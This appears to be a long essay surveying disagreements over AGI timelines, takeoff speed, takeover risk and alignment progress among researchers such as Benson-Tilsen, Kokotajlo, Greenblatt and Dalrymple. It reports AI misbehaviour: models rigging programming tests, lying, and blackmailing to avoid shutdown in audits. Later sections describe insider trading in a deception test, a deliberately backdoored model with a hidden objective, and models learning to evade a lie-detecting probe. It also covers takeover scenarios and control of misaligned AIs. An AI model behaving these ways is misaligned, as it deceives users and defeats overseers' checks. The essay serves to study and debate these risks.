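One reader objected that evolution produced general intelligence without any insight, so there can't be many hard obstacles, and that language models show engineers have already passed some of them. Benson-Tilsen replied that evolution searched across many design features at once, over a huge amount of time. He thinks that making a computer repeat the search with little computation would itself take new ideas.

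### Why alignment would be slow too

In the 2023 post, Benson-Tilsen wrote that nobody has good reason to think any current idea would produce an AGI that is aligned or accepts correction. He wrote that if AGI came in five years, everyone would die, because researchers would not have solved alignment well enough by then.

If progress works as he describes, more time helps alignment less than one might expect, because alignment also needs deep ideas about minds and few people can supply them. Another decade would give those people a few more chances to have the next idea rather than ten years of steady progress. In the terms used earlier, the same argument makes both *T* and *N* large. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, which compares ways of making people more intelligent, Benson-Tilsen writes that humanity has "some decades". He thinks the philosophical problems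 are too hard for the present population to solve in that time.

This doesn't yet show that *N* is larger than *T*, since building AGI also takes hard ideas. One reason to think *N* is larger is that developers can make a system work without fully understanding it, but need to understand it much better to know that it is safe. Another is that they can keep trying after failed attempts to build AGI, but a single unnoticed fault in a superintelligence could kill everyone.

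The direct evidence is limited. Doom Debates' 2025 interview with Benson-Tilsen, *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies*, has a segment on the state of alignment research called "0% Progress". That judgement comes from someone who spent seven years at MIRI, and Christiano considers MIRI's failure weak evidence about alignment in general. A researcher who thinks ordinary engineering will solve alignment through many small improvements has little reason to accept the judgement.

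### The exchange with Demski

Many of the people Benson-Tilsen talks to are much more confident than he is that AGI is near. He asked one of them, the alignment researcher Abram Demski, to defend that confidence, and they published the exchange as *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). Benson-Tilsen understood Demski to put about 50% on fast, self-improving general AI by 2029. Later in the exchange the figure is 60% by 2030. Benson-Tilsen said he would have disagreed even with 15%, but would have found it less strange.

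They agreed on many weaknesses of the models of the time, which did badly at novel tasks and needed far more data than people do. Demski had found that a model could teach him category theory, a branch of mathematics, as well as an interactive textbook could. But it made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the theory in a slightly new way.

Demski's best argument is that developers change how they train models when the old method reaches its limit. A model that only imitates human writing is unlikely to surpass the people who wrote it. RLHF raised the limit to what human raters can recognise as good. Training on problems whose answers a computer can check raised it again, to what people can test, which may be far beyond what they can do themselves. Demski also thinks AI could speed up research without being very creative. If it did the laborious part, human researchers would have more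 time for ideas, and the next change of method would come sooner.

Benson-Tilsen's best argument is that training data leaves out most of the thinking behind discoveries. Mathematicians publish their proofs but almost never the false starts and half-formed ideas that led to them, so a model that learns from proofs does not learn how people find them. He doubted that rewards could fill the gap, because most training rewards short, separate tasks, whereas evolution favoured any change that made a brain think better over 20 years. He accepted that automation would speed up progress towards AGI, but thought it unlikely to more than double the pace. He also doubted that companies were working on the necessary ideas. If they were not, doing their present work three times as fast would not help.

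Demski answered that progress in many technical fields comes from small improvements, and that Benson-Tilsen had not shown why AI should need once-in-a-century insights. The criticism is fair, because AI's recent history looks more like Demski's description. But Benson-Tilsen is right that this history doesn't justify 60%, since progress could continue in the same way for years and still fall short of AGI in 2030.

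Demski's confidence also rests partly on his belief that spending on computing cannot keep growing at its present rate much beyond 2030. If superintelligence has not arrived by then, he expects the chance of its arriving in any later year to fall sharply. His forecast is therefore split between a short timeline and a long one, and reaching 2030 without superintelligence would move him much closer to Benson-Tilsen's view.

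Demski also admitted that for several years his timelines had depended heavily on "whoever I have talked with most recently". His median time to superintelligence was decades after talking to Benson-Tilsen or another researcher, Sam Eisenstat, and less than ten years after talking to Kokotajlo or Samuel Buteau. This is a reason not to read much into anybody's exact median. It also means that people who talk to one another and give similar forecasts may not have reached them independently. Benson-Tilsen had the same worry in 2023, when he wrote that many people in the field were deferring to others.

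### A test from mathematics

In 2025 Demski reported that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, it typically produced a plausible proof with a basic logical error in one step. Newer models still made such errors, but the errors were harder to spot. In 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and Shapira (2026) discussed the result in a livestream at the end of May.

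The mathematician Paul Erdős made the conjecture about 80 years ago. It concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2*n* pairs. Erdős found that a grid with carefully chosen spacing gives slightly more, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More exactly, he thought the largest possible number of pairs grows more slowly than *n*^(1+δ) for every fixed δ above zero. Disproving this requires showing that, for some fixed δ above zero, there are arrangements of ever more points with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs.

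The announcement comes from OpenAI itself. Shapira also links to remarks on the result by Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, but these alone do not amount to an independent check of the proof. If the proof is correct, language models can produce important new mathematics, and Demski's experience in 2025 no longer describes what the best models can do.

Benson-Tilsen's claim is narrower than that. He had said he would think the end much closer if a model produced new concepts as good as a human scientist's, and about as often, in a field that needed them. For example, he would have been impressed if a model had been the first to think of one of the standard notions of curvature. He later allowed that models might occasionally form a new concept, so one example would not refute him. A disproof can come from combining known tools in a new way, and checking that it is correct does not show whether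 it contains an idea that other mathematicians will use.

Benson-Tilsen set this test before the result, so he did not invent it to explain the result away. But the test is vague enough that he could keep judging new results insufficient. Demski had already complained that people who set such tests risk picking whatever AI has not done yet and calling it fundamental.

The result should move a neutral reader some way towards Demski, whose argument gave more reason to expect it. A similar success in another field would be stronger evidence, because mathematical answers are unusually easy to check, and training on checkable problems should work best there. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* treats the breakthrough as one exhibit and AI's continuing struggle to run a business as another. (Byrnes's doubt is different again, since he asks whether models can keep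 building new ideas on other new ideas for months or years, which a single proof does not test.)

### Work that pays off in 20 or 50 years

Benson-Tilsen thinks the field neglects projects that would help only if AGI is decades away, and that this would be a mistake even if the common forecast were correct. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose ten funders have $10 million each and all put a 70% chance on AGI within ten years. Each looks for the best use of its own money and chooses a project that would help within ten years. Together they spend $100 million on such projects, although the last few million achieve little, and nothing on projects for the 30% chance that AGI takes longer. They would do better if each considered what the others were already paying for. The shortage of slow projects also sustains itself, because people don't propose projects they expect nobody to fund,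 so funders see few good ones.

This is a good argument for spending something on slow projects, though it does not show which ones deserve the money. Besides alignment research, moratoria on capabilities research and public explanation of the danger, Benson-Tilsen picked out two in 2023. One was confrontation-worthy empathy, his term for understanding AI developers so well that someone could tell them their success would kill everyone and have them take it in. The other was human intelligence enhancement, which has since become his main work and found some support. In April 2026, in *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*, he invited proposals for a round of grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he was helping to advise. He listed research on brains, reproductive biology and chromosome engineering, as well as ethics and policy.

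### Smarter people as a way out

He wants to create many people seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability. About one person in a billion is six standard deviations above the mean and about one in a trillion is seven, so today's population would be expected to include about eight people at six and none at seven. MIRI supports enhancement for a similar reason. *Why would making humans smarter help?* argues that whether people think they have solved alignment is only weakly connected to whether they have.

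In 2023 Benson-Tilsen wrote that getting enhanced humans one year sooner would be almost as valuable as getting AGI one year later. He attached the condition that alignment is too hard for present people to solve in time but not too hard for enhanced ones. Let *E* be the number of years until enhanced people can start on the problem and *S* the number of years they need to solve it. They finish in time if

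*E* + *S* < *T*.

Taking a year off *E* improves the odds that the enhanced people finish before AGI arrives exactly as much as adding a year to *T* does. The overall value is only "almost" the same, presumably because a later AGI would also give every other safety effort another year. Either change affects those odds only if AGI would otherwise have arrived in the last year before the enhanced people finished. The chance of that is about 0.9% on his 2023 figures, so a year gained this way reduces the risk by at most 0.9 percentage points.

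He made a similar estimate in March 2026, in *New cause area* (2026), for people who expect AGI much sooner than he does. Even if the median is less than 15 years away, he wrote, having a way out in 40 years instead of 50 might lower the risk by something like one percentage point. With a median of 15 years and the same chance of AGI every year, the chance that it arrives between years 40 and 50 is

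2^(−40/15) − 2^(−50/15) ≈ 0.157 − 0.099 ≈ 6%.

His estimate therefore fits if enhanced people would prevent about one in six of those catastrophes. On that estimate, someone with short timelines has a reason to support some of this work, but little reason to make it a priority.

Even on Benson-Tilsen's own AGI forecast, the children may grow up too late to help. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) estimates that the technology is 15 to 30 years from wide use and that the children would then need at least 20 years to grow up. They would therefore start contributing between about 2060 and 2075. Benson-Tilsen's 2023 figures imply a roughly 30 to 50% chance that AGI will have arrived by then. He thinks the children could contribute at 15 to 20, and mentions that John von Neumann was doing significant mathematics at about 20, but starting a few years earlier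 would help only a little.

The biology may also take longer than this. According to a 2019 paper cited by Mother Jones, parents choosing among five embryos could expect an average gain of 2.5 IQ points. Seven standard deviations are 105 points on the usual scale, or 42 times as much. Sophie von Stumm, a psychologist at the University of York, calls selecting embryos for intelligence "pretty impossible" at present. Gene editing might do more, but editing an embryo for a complex trait would mean changing dozens to thousands of sequences, many of which nobody understands. By comparison, doctors treating a baby with a rare liver disorder in 2025 had to alter only two DNA base pairs in a well-understood gene. Most developed countries also prohibit or tightly restrict embryo editing. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that he is not a trained biologist, and has offered to pay experts to criticise his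 technical arguments.

Enhanced people might also make matters worse by building AGI sooner. If enhanced researchers shortened *T* by more than they shortened the work on alignment, the plan would backfire. Benson-Tilsen, writing as TsviBT (2025), discussed this objection in *HIA and X-risk part 1* after several people had raised it. A few months later, he still thought enhancement would probably help but said he was not sure.

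Some readers of *New cause area* objected on moral grounds. One argued that Benson-Tilsen would not control how societies used the technology, and that groups who consider others genetically inferior have long persecuted them. He replied that he opposes eugenic policies, such as paying certain kinds of people to have children, and wants the technology to be cheap and open to everyone. His reply makes his own intentions clear but gives little assurance about what governments would do decades from now.

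### Why he still wants a halt

A pause is his top priority, and enhancement is meant to give humanity a way to end the pause safely. In the interview on Doom Debates, he argued that people should stop developing AGI and should stigmatise the work, the way they stigmatise research that makes viruses more dangerous. His reason does not depend on AGI being close. He told Demski that companies should stop immediately even if their work had only about a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, and he thought the true chance was higher.

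His theory of progress affects what kind of halt would help. Limits on large training runs would address the small chance that present methods are enough for AGI. If AGI requires several new ideas, those limits would do much less to delay it, as with the new kind of AI that Byrnes expects. Governments would then probably have to restrict research as well to gain the decades that enhancement needs.

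## Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and Shlegeris: AI research automated within years

Benson-Tilsen doubts that automation would more than double the pace of progress towards AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, expects it to soon multiply the pace many times over. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he gives a 50% chance that AI will have taken over all of AI research by the end of 2028. He expects superintelligence not long after.

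Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research co-wrote *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for slowing AI down. His colleague Buck Shlegeris has said that the project's forecasting model roughly matches his view of how long AI would take to get from a weak form of AGI to superintelligence. Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and Shlegeris all consider the danger severe, but Kokotajlo and Greenblatt, unlike MIRI, think a determined effort over several years would probably solve alignment.

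### How automated research could speed itself up

In recursive self-improvement, each AI helps to build a better one. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more effort.

Suppose that every doubling of AI's efficiency makes research *g* times faster, but also makes the next doubling take *h* times as much work. If the first doubling takes 12 months, doubling number *n* takes

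12 × (*h*/*g*)^(*n*−1) months.

The invented values below show how much depends on the ratio. Ten doublings amount to roughly a thousandfold improvement.

| Research speeds up by (*g*) | Work increases by (*h*) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | Under 4 years |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 2 | 50 years |

In the top row, each gain speeds up the next, and most of the progress comes near the end. In the bottom row, AI still helps, but progress slows down. Nobody knows which row is closest to what will happen once AI does nearly all the research, because no company has reached that stage.

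A better algorithm also has no effect until a company has trained a model with it. The AI Futures Project's model originally left out this delay. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added it in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* of August 2026, which made takeoff in the model somewhat slower. The model still leaves out AI that designs and makes better chips, which would speed up takeoff. Lifland shortens his own takeoff forecast to allow for this. Halstead caps the length of takeoff in most of his simulations for the same reason, but in a quarter of them he makes it last at least six months, in case real research has bottlenecks that the model lacks.

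*AI 2027*, the group's April 2025 scenario, illustrates the top row. In 80,000 Hours' video summary, a fictional company has an AI in 2026 that speeds up its research by 50%. In March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of a successor, which do the work of 50,000 of the best programmers at 30 times human speed. Within months the next model makes a year's progress every week. The company's alignment team then finds evidence that this model is working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to stop using it while a Chinese rival is two months behind. In one ending, the company keeps using the model and everyone dies.

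Kokotajlo says that if some further task needs a new paradigm, companies will find one faster once AI does their research. His argument therefore does not require today's methods to be enough for superintelligence. This partly answers Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen, but it works only if the automated researchers can come up with the kind of ideas that Benson-Tilsen thinks models lack.

### Kokotajlo's dates and how they moved

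The dates in *AI 2027* were close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing, according to Lifland in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By September 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI to 2029. He told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that he did so mainly because his group had built a better forecasting model, and partly because of new evidence on how little AI was helping programmers.

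The group now forecasts several milestones separately. One is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved about a year and a half earlier. The August update moved the forecasts slightly earlier again.

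Kokotajlo's dates have therefore moved about two years later and then part of the way back, but these moves are small compared with his uncertainty. In January 2026 he gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2195 or never. The late tail partly reflects the 10 to 20% chance he gave in 2025 that AI would reach a long plateau. It also reflects the model's assumption that computing power and the research workforce will grow more slowly in later decades, which the AI Futures Project has mentioned as a reason for the skew toward late dates. If superintelligence doesn't arrive during the next several years of very fast growth in spending, the same amount of progress could take much longer afterward.

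### What the measurements support

The forecasts relied at first on work by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model can complete at a given rate of success. In September 2025 models could handle coding tasks of about an hour, and the figure was doubling roughly every six months. At that rate they would reach tasks of one working month, about 167 hours, after

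log₂(167) × 6 ≈ 44 months.

By April 2026 Kokotajlo thought the horizon was doubling every four months, which cuts the wait to about 30 months. He also lowered his estimate of how long a task an automated coder must be able to do, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. It rests on his impression of one model, so it is weaker support for an earlier date than the trend is.

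*AI 2027* predicted that the horizon would grow faster than exponentially. Kokotajlo thinks this is happening but admits it is hard to tell, because METR's tasks have become too easy for the best models and METR has mostly stopped publishing scores for those models.

In August the group therefore gave most weight to another quantity, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Call it *u*. The simplest version of the method assumes that *u* − 1, the part of the speed AI adds, doubles every *d* months. Kokotajlo puts the speed-up of an automated coder at about 20, so the wait is

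*d* × log₂(19 / (*u* − 1)) months.

His own estimates are *u* = 2 and *d* = 5. The table compares the result with the same formula's results for other estimates discussed in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

| Source of the speed-up today | *u* | *d* (months) | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff survey | 4 | 3.5 | Spring 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | 2 | 5 | Spring 2028 |
| METR study, upper figure | 1.2 | 5 | Spring 2029 |
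| METR study, lower figure | 1.04 | 5 | Spring 2030 |

The estimates of today's speed-up differ greatly, yet the dates are only three years apart. The doubling time affects the dates more. If it were 12 months instead of 5, Kokotajlo's date would be late 2030.

There is good reason to distrust the highest of these figures. In a 2025 METR study, experienced programmers believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Anthropic's staff may overrate their tools in the same way. However, their average estimate rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which a constant bias would not explain. METR's later figures are probably too low, since programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many programmers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on each task a poor measure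 of the benefit.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, gives a less dramatic picture. The August update puts the best model at 161 and the rate of increase at 15 points a year. Such rapid progress supports short timelines, but the rate would have to rise to show that AI was speeding up AI research.

Kokotajlo also uses revenue to estimate when AGI will arrive. He estimates that AI able to do every job would earn about $40 trillion a year, and he expects the developer of the first AGI to be earning far less than that when it appears. OpenAI's revenue has roughly tripled each year, and at that rate it would reach this range in the early 2030s. Anthropic's has grown about tenfold a year, but he does not expect that rate to last. Revenue is only a rough guide to how capable a company's AI is, because it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips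 the company uses to serve customers.

Kokotajlo was struck that his three methods, based on time horizons, speed-up and revenue, gave almost the same date for an automated coder. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person chose the inputs to all three, and the August update concedes that its authors may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed what they already thought. Kokotajlo's and Greenblatt's forecasts should not count as separate confirmations either, because Kokotajlo's inputs draw on Greenblatt's private estimate that AI speeds up AI research labour 1.7 times, and Greenblatt's opinion helped persuade him to use a longer doubling time.

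The group also compares events with *AI 2027* and finds that the world is moving about 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Some predictions have failed. China has not merged its AI projects into a single national effort, and AI was speeding up research less than *AI 2027* had assumed.

Writing code is also only part of research. Researchers need what the group calls research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggest that Anthropic's Opus 5 matches human experts at this, but only on tasks whose answers can be checked. Halstead identifies alignment as another possible bottleneck. A model that cheats or misreports results saves users less time, so the speed-up could stall until companies learn to make models more honest.

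On balance, there is strong evidence that programming will be largely automated before 2030. The evidence that full automation of research will follow within months is much weaker, because nobody has measured the ratio that timing depends on.

### Three estimates of the danger

Kokotajlo thinks AI is more likely than not to turn against people under present conditions. He says alignment can probably be solved with enough time, but he does not expect people to have it.

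In an online discussion in 2026, Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. Greenblatt thinks a takeover would kill about half the people now alive, on average across the possible outcomes, and would have a 25% chance of leading to literal extinction within 300 years. Shlegeris mostly agrees, so together their estimates imply about a 9% chance (0.35 × 0.25) of a takeover in the next decade that leads to extinction.

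In his best-known estimate, Greenblatt has written that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% if governments had the political will to coordinate internationally and there was major investment in safety, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try". He also told the magazine that many methods start to break down once models are far beyond human ability, so the 7% does not mean he expects present methods to be good enough.

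It would be a mistake to read Shlegeris's 35% and Greenblatt's 7% as a disagreement. The 35% allows for how companies and governments will probably behave, whereas the 7% assumes that they behave much better than they do now. (If one person held both views, he would believe that a serious effort could prevent most takeovers.)

Neither man considers the lower figures acceptable. Shlegeris once gave a talk about how AI companies might handle the problem, based on a plan that left a 10 to 20% chance of takeover. He later called the plan objectively unacceptable and said he had lost sight of how terrible those odds were because his own estimate had once been much higher.

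### Plans for different amounts of political will

If risk depends on effort, it makes sense to ask what governments could do with different amounts of political will. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and four others published in July 2026, sets out five options for an American president who takes office when companies are about to automate AI research.

| Plan | What happens | Time gained |
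|---|---|---|
| D ("do nothing") | Companies race, and AI increasingly runs the research | None |
| C | The US regulates, but only as much as its lead over China permits | A few months |
| B | As in C, but the US also tries to hold Chinese AI back, perhaps by sabotage | Somewhat more, if it works |
| A | The US and China agree to slow down and check that both comply | About ten years |
| S ("shut it all down") | Governments stop development | As long as the ban lasts |

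Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast, and the AI Futures Project calls it the least bad plan it knows of. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains its schedule in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries agree to limit how capable any AI may be, and they raise the limit together in the early 2030s. In the middle of the decade they stop at about the level of the best human experts. The authors think people could control such AIs even if the AIs were not fully aligned, but they don't think this is true of a superintelligence. Huge numbers of these expert-level AIs then work on alignment, and the pause continues if they have not solved it.

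This is why Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and Shlegeris value time at the critical stage so highly. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in ten years, but he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AIs, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could do it in a few. A year's delay in 2026 gives the field one more year of human work, while a year's delay in 2035 might give it more than humans could do in a century. The argument depends on the AIs being trustworthy, and MIRI objects on this point, since a billion AI researchers who subtly faked their results would be worse than none.

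Kokotajlo thinks the few months available under Plan C are far too little time. Like MIRI, he doubts that tests would reveal every fault in a misaligned AI. Developers may also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence to retrain a model differently. Four stops of three months each would extend a takeoff that would otherwise last 12 months to two years, and a country that started with a six-month lead would lose that lead.

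The disagreement with MIRI is narrower than the plans' names suggest, since Plan A includes pauses and Plan S need not be permanent. The two sides differ mainly over how long an agreement can hold. Alexander notes that the START nuclear treaties lasted for decades but lapsed in 2026, and that the Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years. Plan A assumes that each country might hide 1.5% of its chips, and calculates that a secret project would need more than ten years to produce an uncontrolled takeoff with them. Kokotajlo says he might prefer Plan S if he became convinced that governments could keep a deal stable for decades.

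He and his co-authors put the chance of something like Plan A at only 5 to 20%, and he expects about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. If the risk without it is at least 50%, as his view of present conditions suggests, then raising the chance of Plan A by ten percentage points would reduce the total risk by at least

0.10 × (0.50 − 0.15) = 3.5 percentage points.

Someone who accepts these numbers has reason to work on an unlikely treaty.

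### What they ask for now

Kokotajlo's most distinctive demand is that AI companies publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres, while keeping conversations with customers private. Outsiders could then do better safety research and see whether a company was giving its AI a hidden agenda. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. He disagreed, though he thinks full transparency may be the part of the plan least likely to happen.

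His group's role-playing exercises illustrate why he cares about this. In about ten of them, players assumed at the start that the United States and China wanted something like Plan A. These went better on average than those that began with a race, but roughly two ended in an AI takeover after a slowdown. In one, governments restricted computing power without monitoring how companies used it. Researchers made little progress on alignment in the extra years, and then a new administration removed the limits. Such games can show what the players find plausible but cannot show how real governments would act.

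Kokotajlo has also changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before asking China to match it. He wants to cap the computing power used for research, for example by requiring companies to use 80% of their chips to serve customers and 20% for research and development. This would slow the feedback loop without taking AI away from the people who use it. He also asks the government to track chips, protect whistleblowers and hire experts who can evaluate models. The AI Futures Project records that he testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, after several laboratory leaders had called for slower development.

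Greenblatt's estimate puts more weight on a combination of international coordination and spending on safety. Redwood's research on using possibly misaligned AIs safely could help under Plan A, but a company could also adopt the results under Plan C or even Plan D. The work is therefore a hedge in case Kokotajlo's political proposals fail, although a few months of using such AIs carefully would not solve the problem of superintelligence.

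### If the agreement collapses

Critics of Plan A worry about what they call dry tinder, the overhang of chips that would speed up a new race if the deal failed. *Plan A by AI 2040* describes the worst case for the proposal, in which a shortage of chips would have kept AI research from accelerating much and the risk of extinction was only 10%. A failed slowdown could then remove the shortage and cause the sudden takeoff it was supposed to prevent. Kokotajlo himself says that a resumed race might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power.

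He replies that the deal must be reversible. Each country would be able to destroy the other's new data centres, through remote switches or because the buildings stood in third countries, so if the deal collapsed, both sides would return to roughly the computing power they started with. They would also have learned a great deal about alignment in the meantime. He concludes that a failed deal would be messy but no worse than never having made one.

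That conclusion is too confident. The switches might deal with the chips, but they could not destroy the better algorithms that companies had published under the transparency rules, which would also speed up a new race. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the further problem that governments able to destroy each other's most valuable investments may face a series of crises like the Cuban missile crisis. Whether the gamble is worthwhile depends on the alternative. For someone who puts the risk without a deal at 10%, the chance that the deal would collapse is a strong reason to look for something less drastic. Kokotajlo puts the risk above 50% and expects a takeoff within a few years anyway, so he has much less to lose by gambling on a deal.

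## Researchers who find alignment easier than expected

Kokotajlo is willing to gamble on a treaty because he thinks alignment will probably fail under present conditions. Some researchers, by contrast, became much more hopeful during 2025. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked on alignment at FAR.AI and Redwood Research, told Transformer that he quit his job in December 2025 because there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The new estimate assumes no further progress on alignment.

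Two researchers at Anthropic are more guarded, as both think the hardest part of the problem is still ahead. Even so, Jan Leike, who leads its Alignment Science team, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that he had never been more optimistic. Evan Hubinger, who leads the team that stress-tests Anthropic's alignment work, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (late 2025) that most current models are "pretty well aligned".

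Dalrymple now sees less need to slow AI down, as one might naively expect of all four researchers, but partly for reasons unrelated to alignment. Leike and Hubinger mainly want much more alignment research before time runs out.

### Values learned from text

In the 2010s many researchers expected advanced AI to learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, as AlphaGo Zero did, and nobody knew how to teach such a system what people value. Language models instead start from human writing, which is full of people's judgements about how to behave.

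Garriga-Alonso once wrote, in the Future of Life Institute profile *Adrià Garriga Alonso*, that a superhuman AI would clearly understand human values but that nobody knew how to make it act on them. He expected humanity to lose control of its future after a few generations of AI-driven development. He now argues, in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, that models learn good and bad from human text, and that fairly little further training then makes them good. He describes them as nice and somewhat naive, like a very clever 12-year-old. He has also pointed out that companies now steer models largely with written principles, which could work only if the models already had a detailed concept of goodness.

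Until about 2012, Dalrymple believed that an AI better than people at everything would also be better at morality. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, he concluded that a machine could become a dangerous strategist without becoming wise. He still thinks this is possible, but he now believes that the most efficient way to build a capable AI is to have it learn nearly all human concepts, including moral ones.

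Dalrymple, known online as davidad, explained the change to Vals in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions in davidad's understanding*. He said that models are probably now "in the right basin". He thinks that if they keep reflecting on and improving themselves, they will more likely than not settle on good values, as a ball inside the rim of a bowl rolls to the bottom, but he does not claim that they have done so yet. He also said that an AI trained from scratch by reinforcement learning would almost certainly miss the basin, and he still regards AlphaZero as a compelling example of how to build an amoral optimiser. Byrnes expects the next kind of AI to learn in much that way, so Dalrymple's optimism would not apply to it.

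Gabriel Alfour, who wants a long slowdown, challenged the evidence for this in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*. Dalrymple admitted that his confidence had returned "as a result of talking to LLMs about it" and that his 2024 self would have found this very suspicious. Alfour answered that people adapt to whatever they spend time with, so long conversations with models change their sense of what sounds right. He added that Anthropic's model Claude regularly lied to him. Dalrymple agreed that models often deceive users, and blamed both the reinforcement learning that companies use to teach models programming and the hostile instructions that many products give them.

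Alfour makes the better case in this exchange. Dalrymple would be as impressed by a model that had only learned to sound wise as by one that was wise, and he offers little other evidence that a model would stay good if it had real power. His argument that models can learn the relevant concepts from human text is much stronger, but a model could understand a value without acting on it, as Garriga-Alonso used to stress.

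### Fixing one model at a time

Leike bases his optimism more on measurements. Early in 2025 he was worried enough to write an internal memo, because companies had begun to use much more reinforcement learning and their models were behaving worse. Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 rigged programming tests, OpenAI's o3 lied often, and early versions of Anthropic's Opus 4 showed record levels of deception. He feared that more of this training would produce models that secretly pursued their own goals.

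By the end of the year he thought the memo had aged badly. Anthropic's main measure of alignment is an automated audit. Anthropic gives an auditing model a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or an AI that will be shut down unless it harms people. The auditor tries to make the tested model misbehave, and a separate model judges the result. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than Anthropic's May models, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5.

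Anthropic used simple remedies to stop models from doing things like blackmailing people to avoid shutdown. It added some examples of good behaviour, practice scenarios and data for the system that assigns rewards. In its tests, this kind of misbehaviour fell to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave well only for that reason. Leike thinks this explains little of the improvement. Anthropic found a set of training data that was making Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests and removed it, and the final model was both less suspicious and better behaved. This evidence is useful, but it comes from the company that sells the model, and Leike does not extend the claim to other companies' models.

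Garriga-Alonso concludes more broadly from the same record that developers can keep learning from their failures, because no single new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone. New models are expensive and improve slowly during training, and progress so far has been smooth. He expects AI to take 5 to 20 years to cross the range of human ability.

### Models built to misbehave

Researchers also create misbehaviour on purpose, to study it while it is harmless. They call a deliberately misaligned model a "model organism", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists use. Because they know what is wrong with the model, they can check whether a method finds or repairs the fault.

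In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic's researchers wrote documents about an imaginary kind of AI that exploits flaws in its reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. They trained a model on these documents and then rewarded it for some of the habits the documents described. Hubinger reports in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that the model also picked up the unrewarded habits. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective, and three found it. The fourth could question the model but could not see its weights or training data.

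Hubinger hopes developers could use the same effect to instill good traits. If they taught a model a detailed picture of a trustworthy AI and rewarded only the traits that are easy to check, it might acquire the others too. The audit is also encouraging evidence that faults can be detected, but only by people with inside access, and the researchers had planted a fault that was possible to find.

Garriga-Alonso gives more weight to experiments on how models lie. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a model play a stock trader. One trader gave it an illegal tip about a merger, another told it that everyone was counting on it, and the model bought the shares. Instructions that strongly discouraged such misbehaviour cut its rate to nearly 0%, while instructions that strongly encouraged it raised the rate to nearly 100%. Garriga-Alonso concludes that the model was trying to do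 what its users seemed to want.

A 2025 experiment by Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI surprised him more. They trained a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise lies. They then used the probe to reward a model for honesty in a setting that tempted it to lie. According to Garriga-Alonso, lies fell from 25% of cases to 5%, although the experimenters never updated the probe to stop the model from learning to fool it. However, Cundy and Gleave found that under less favourable conditions a model can learn to evade the probe instead of becoming honest. Developers who rely on such a probe therefore need another way to tell whether a model is honest or evading detection, and they may not have one for a model that knows more than they do.

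### Supervising something smarter

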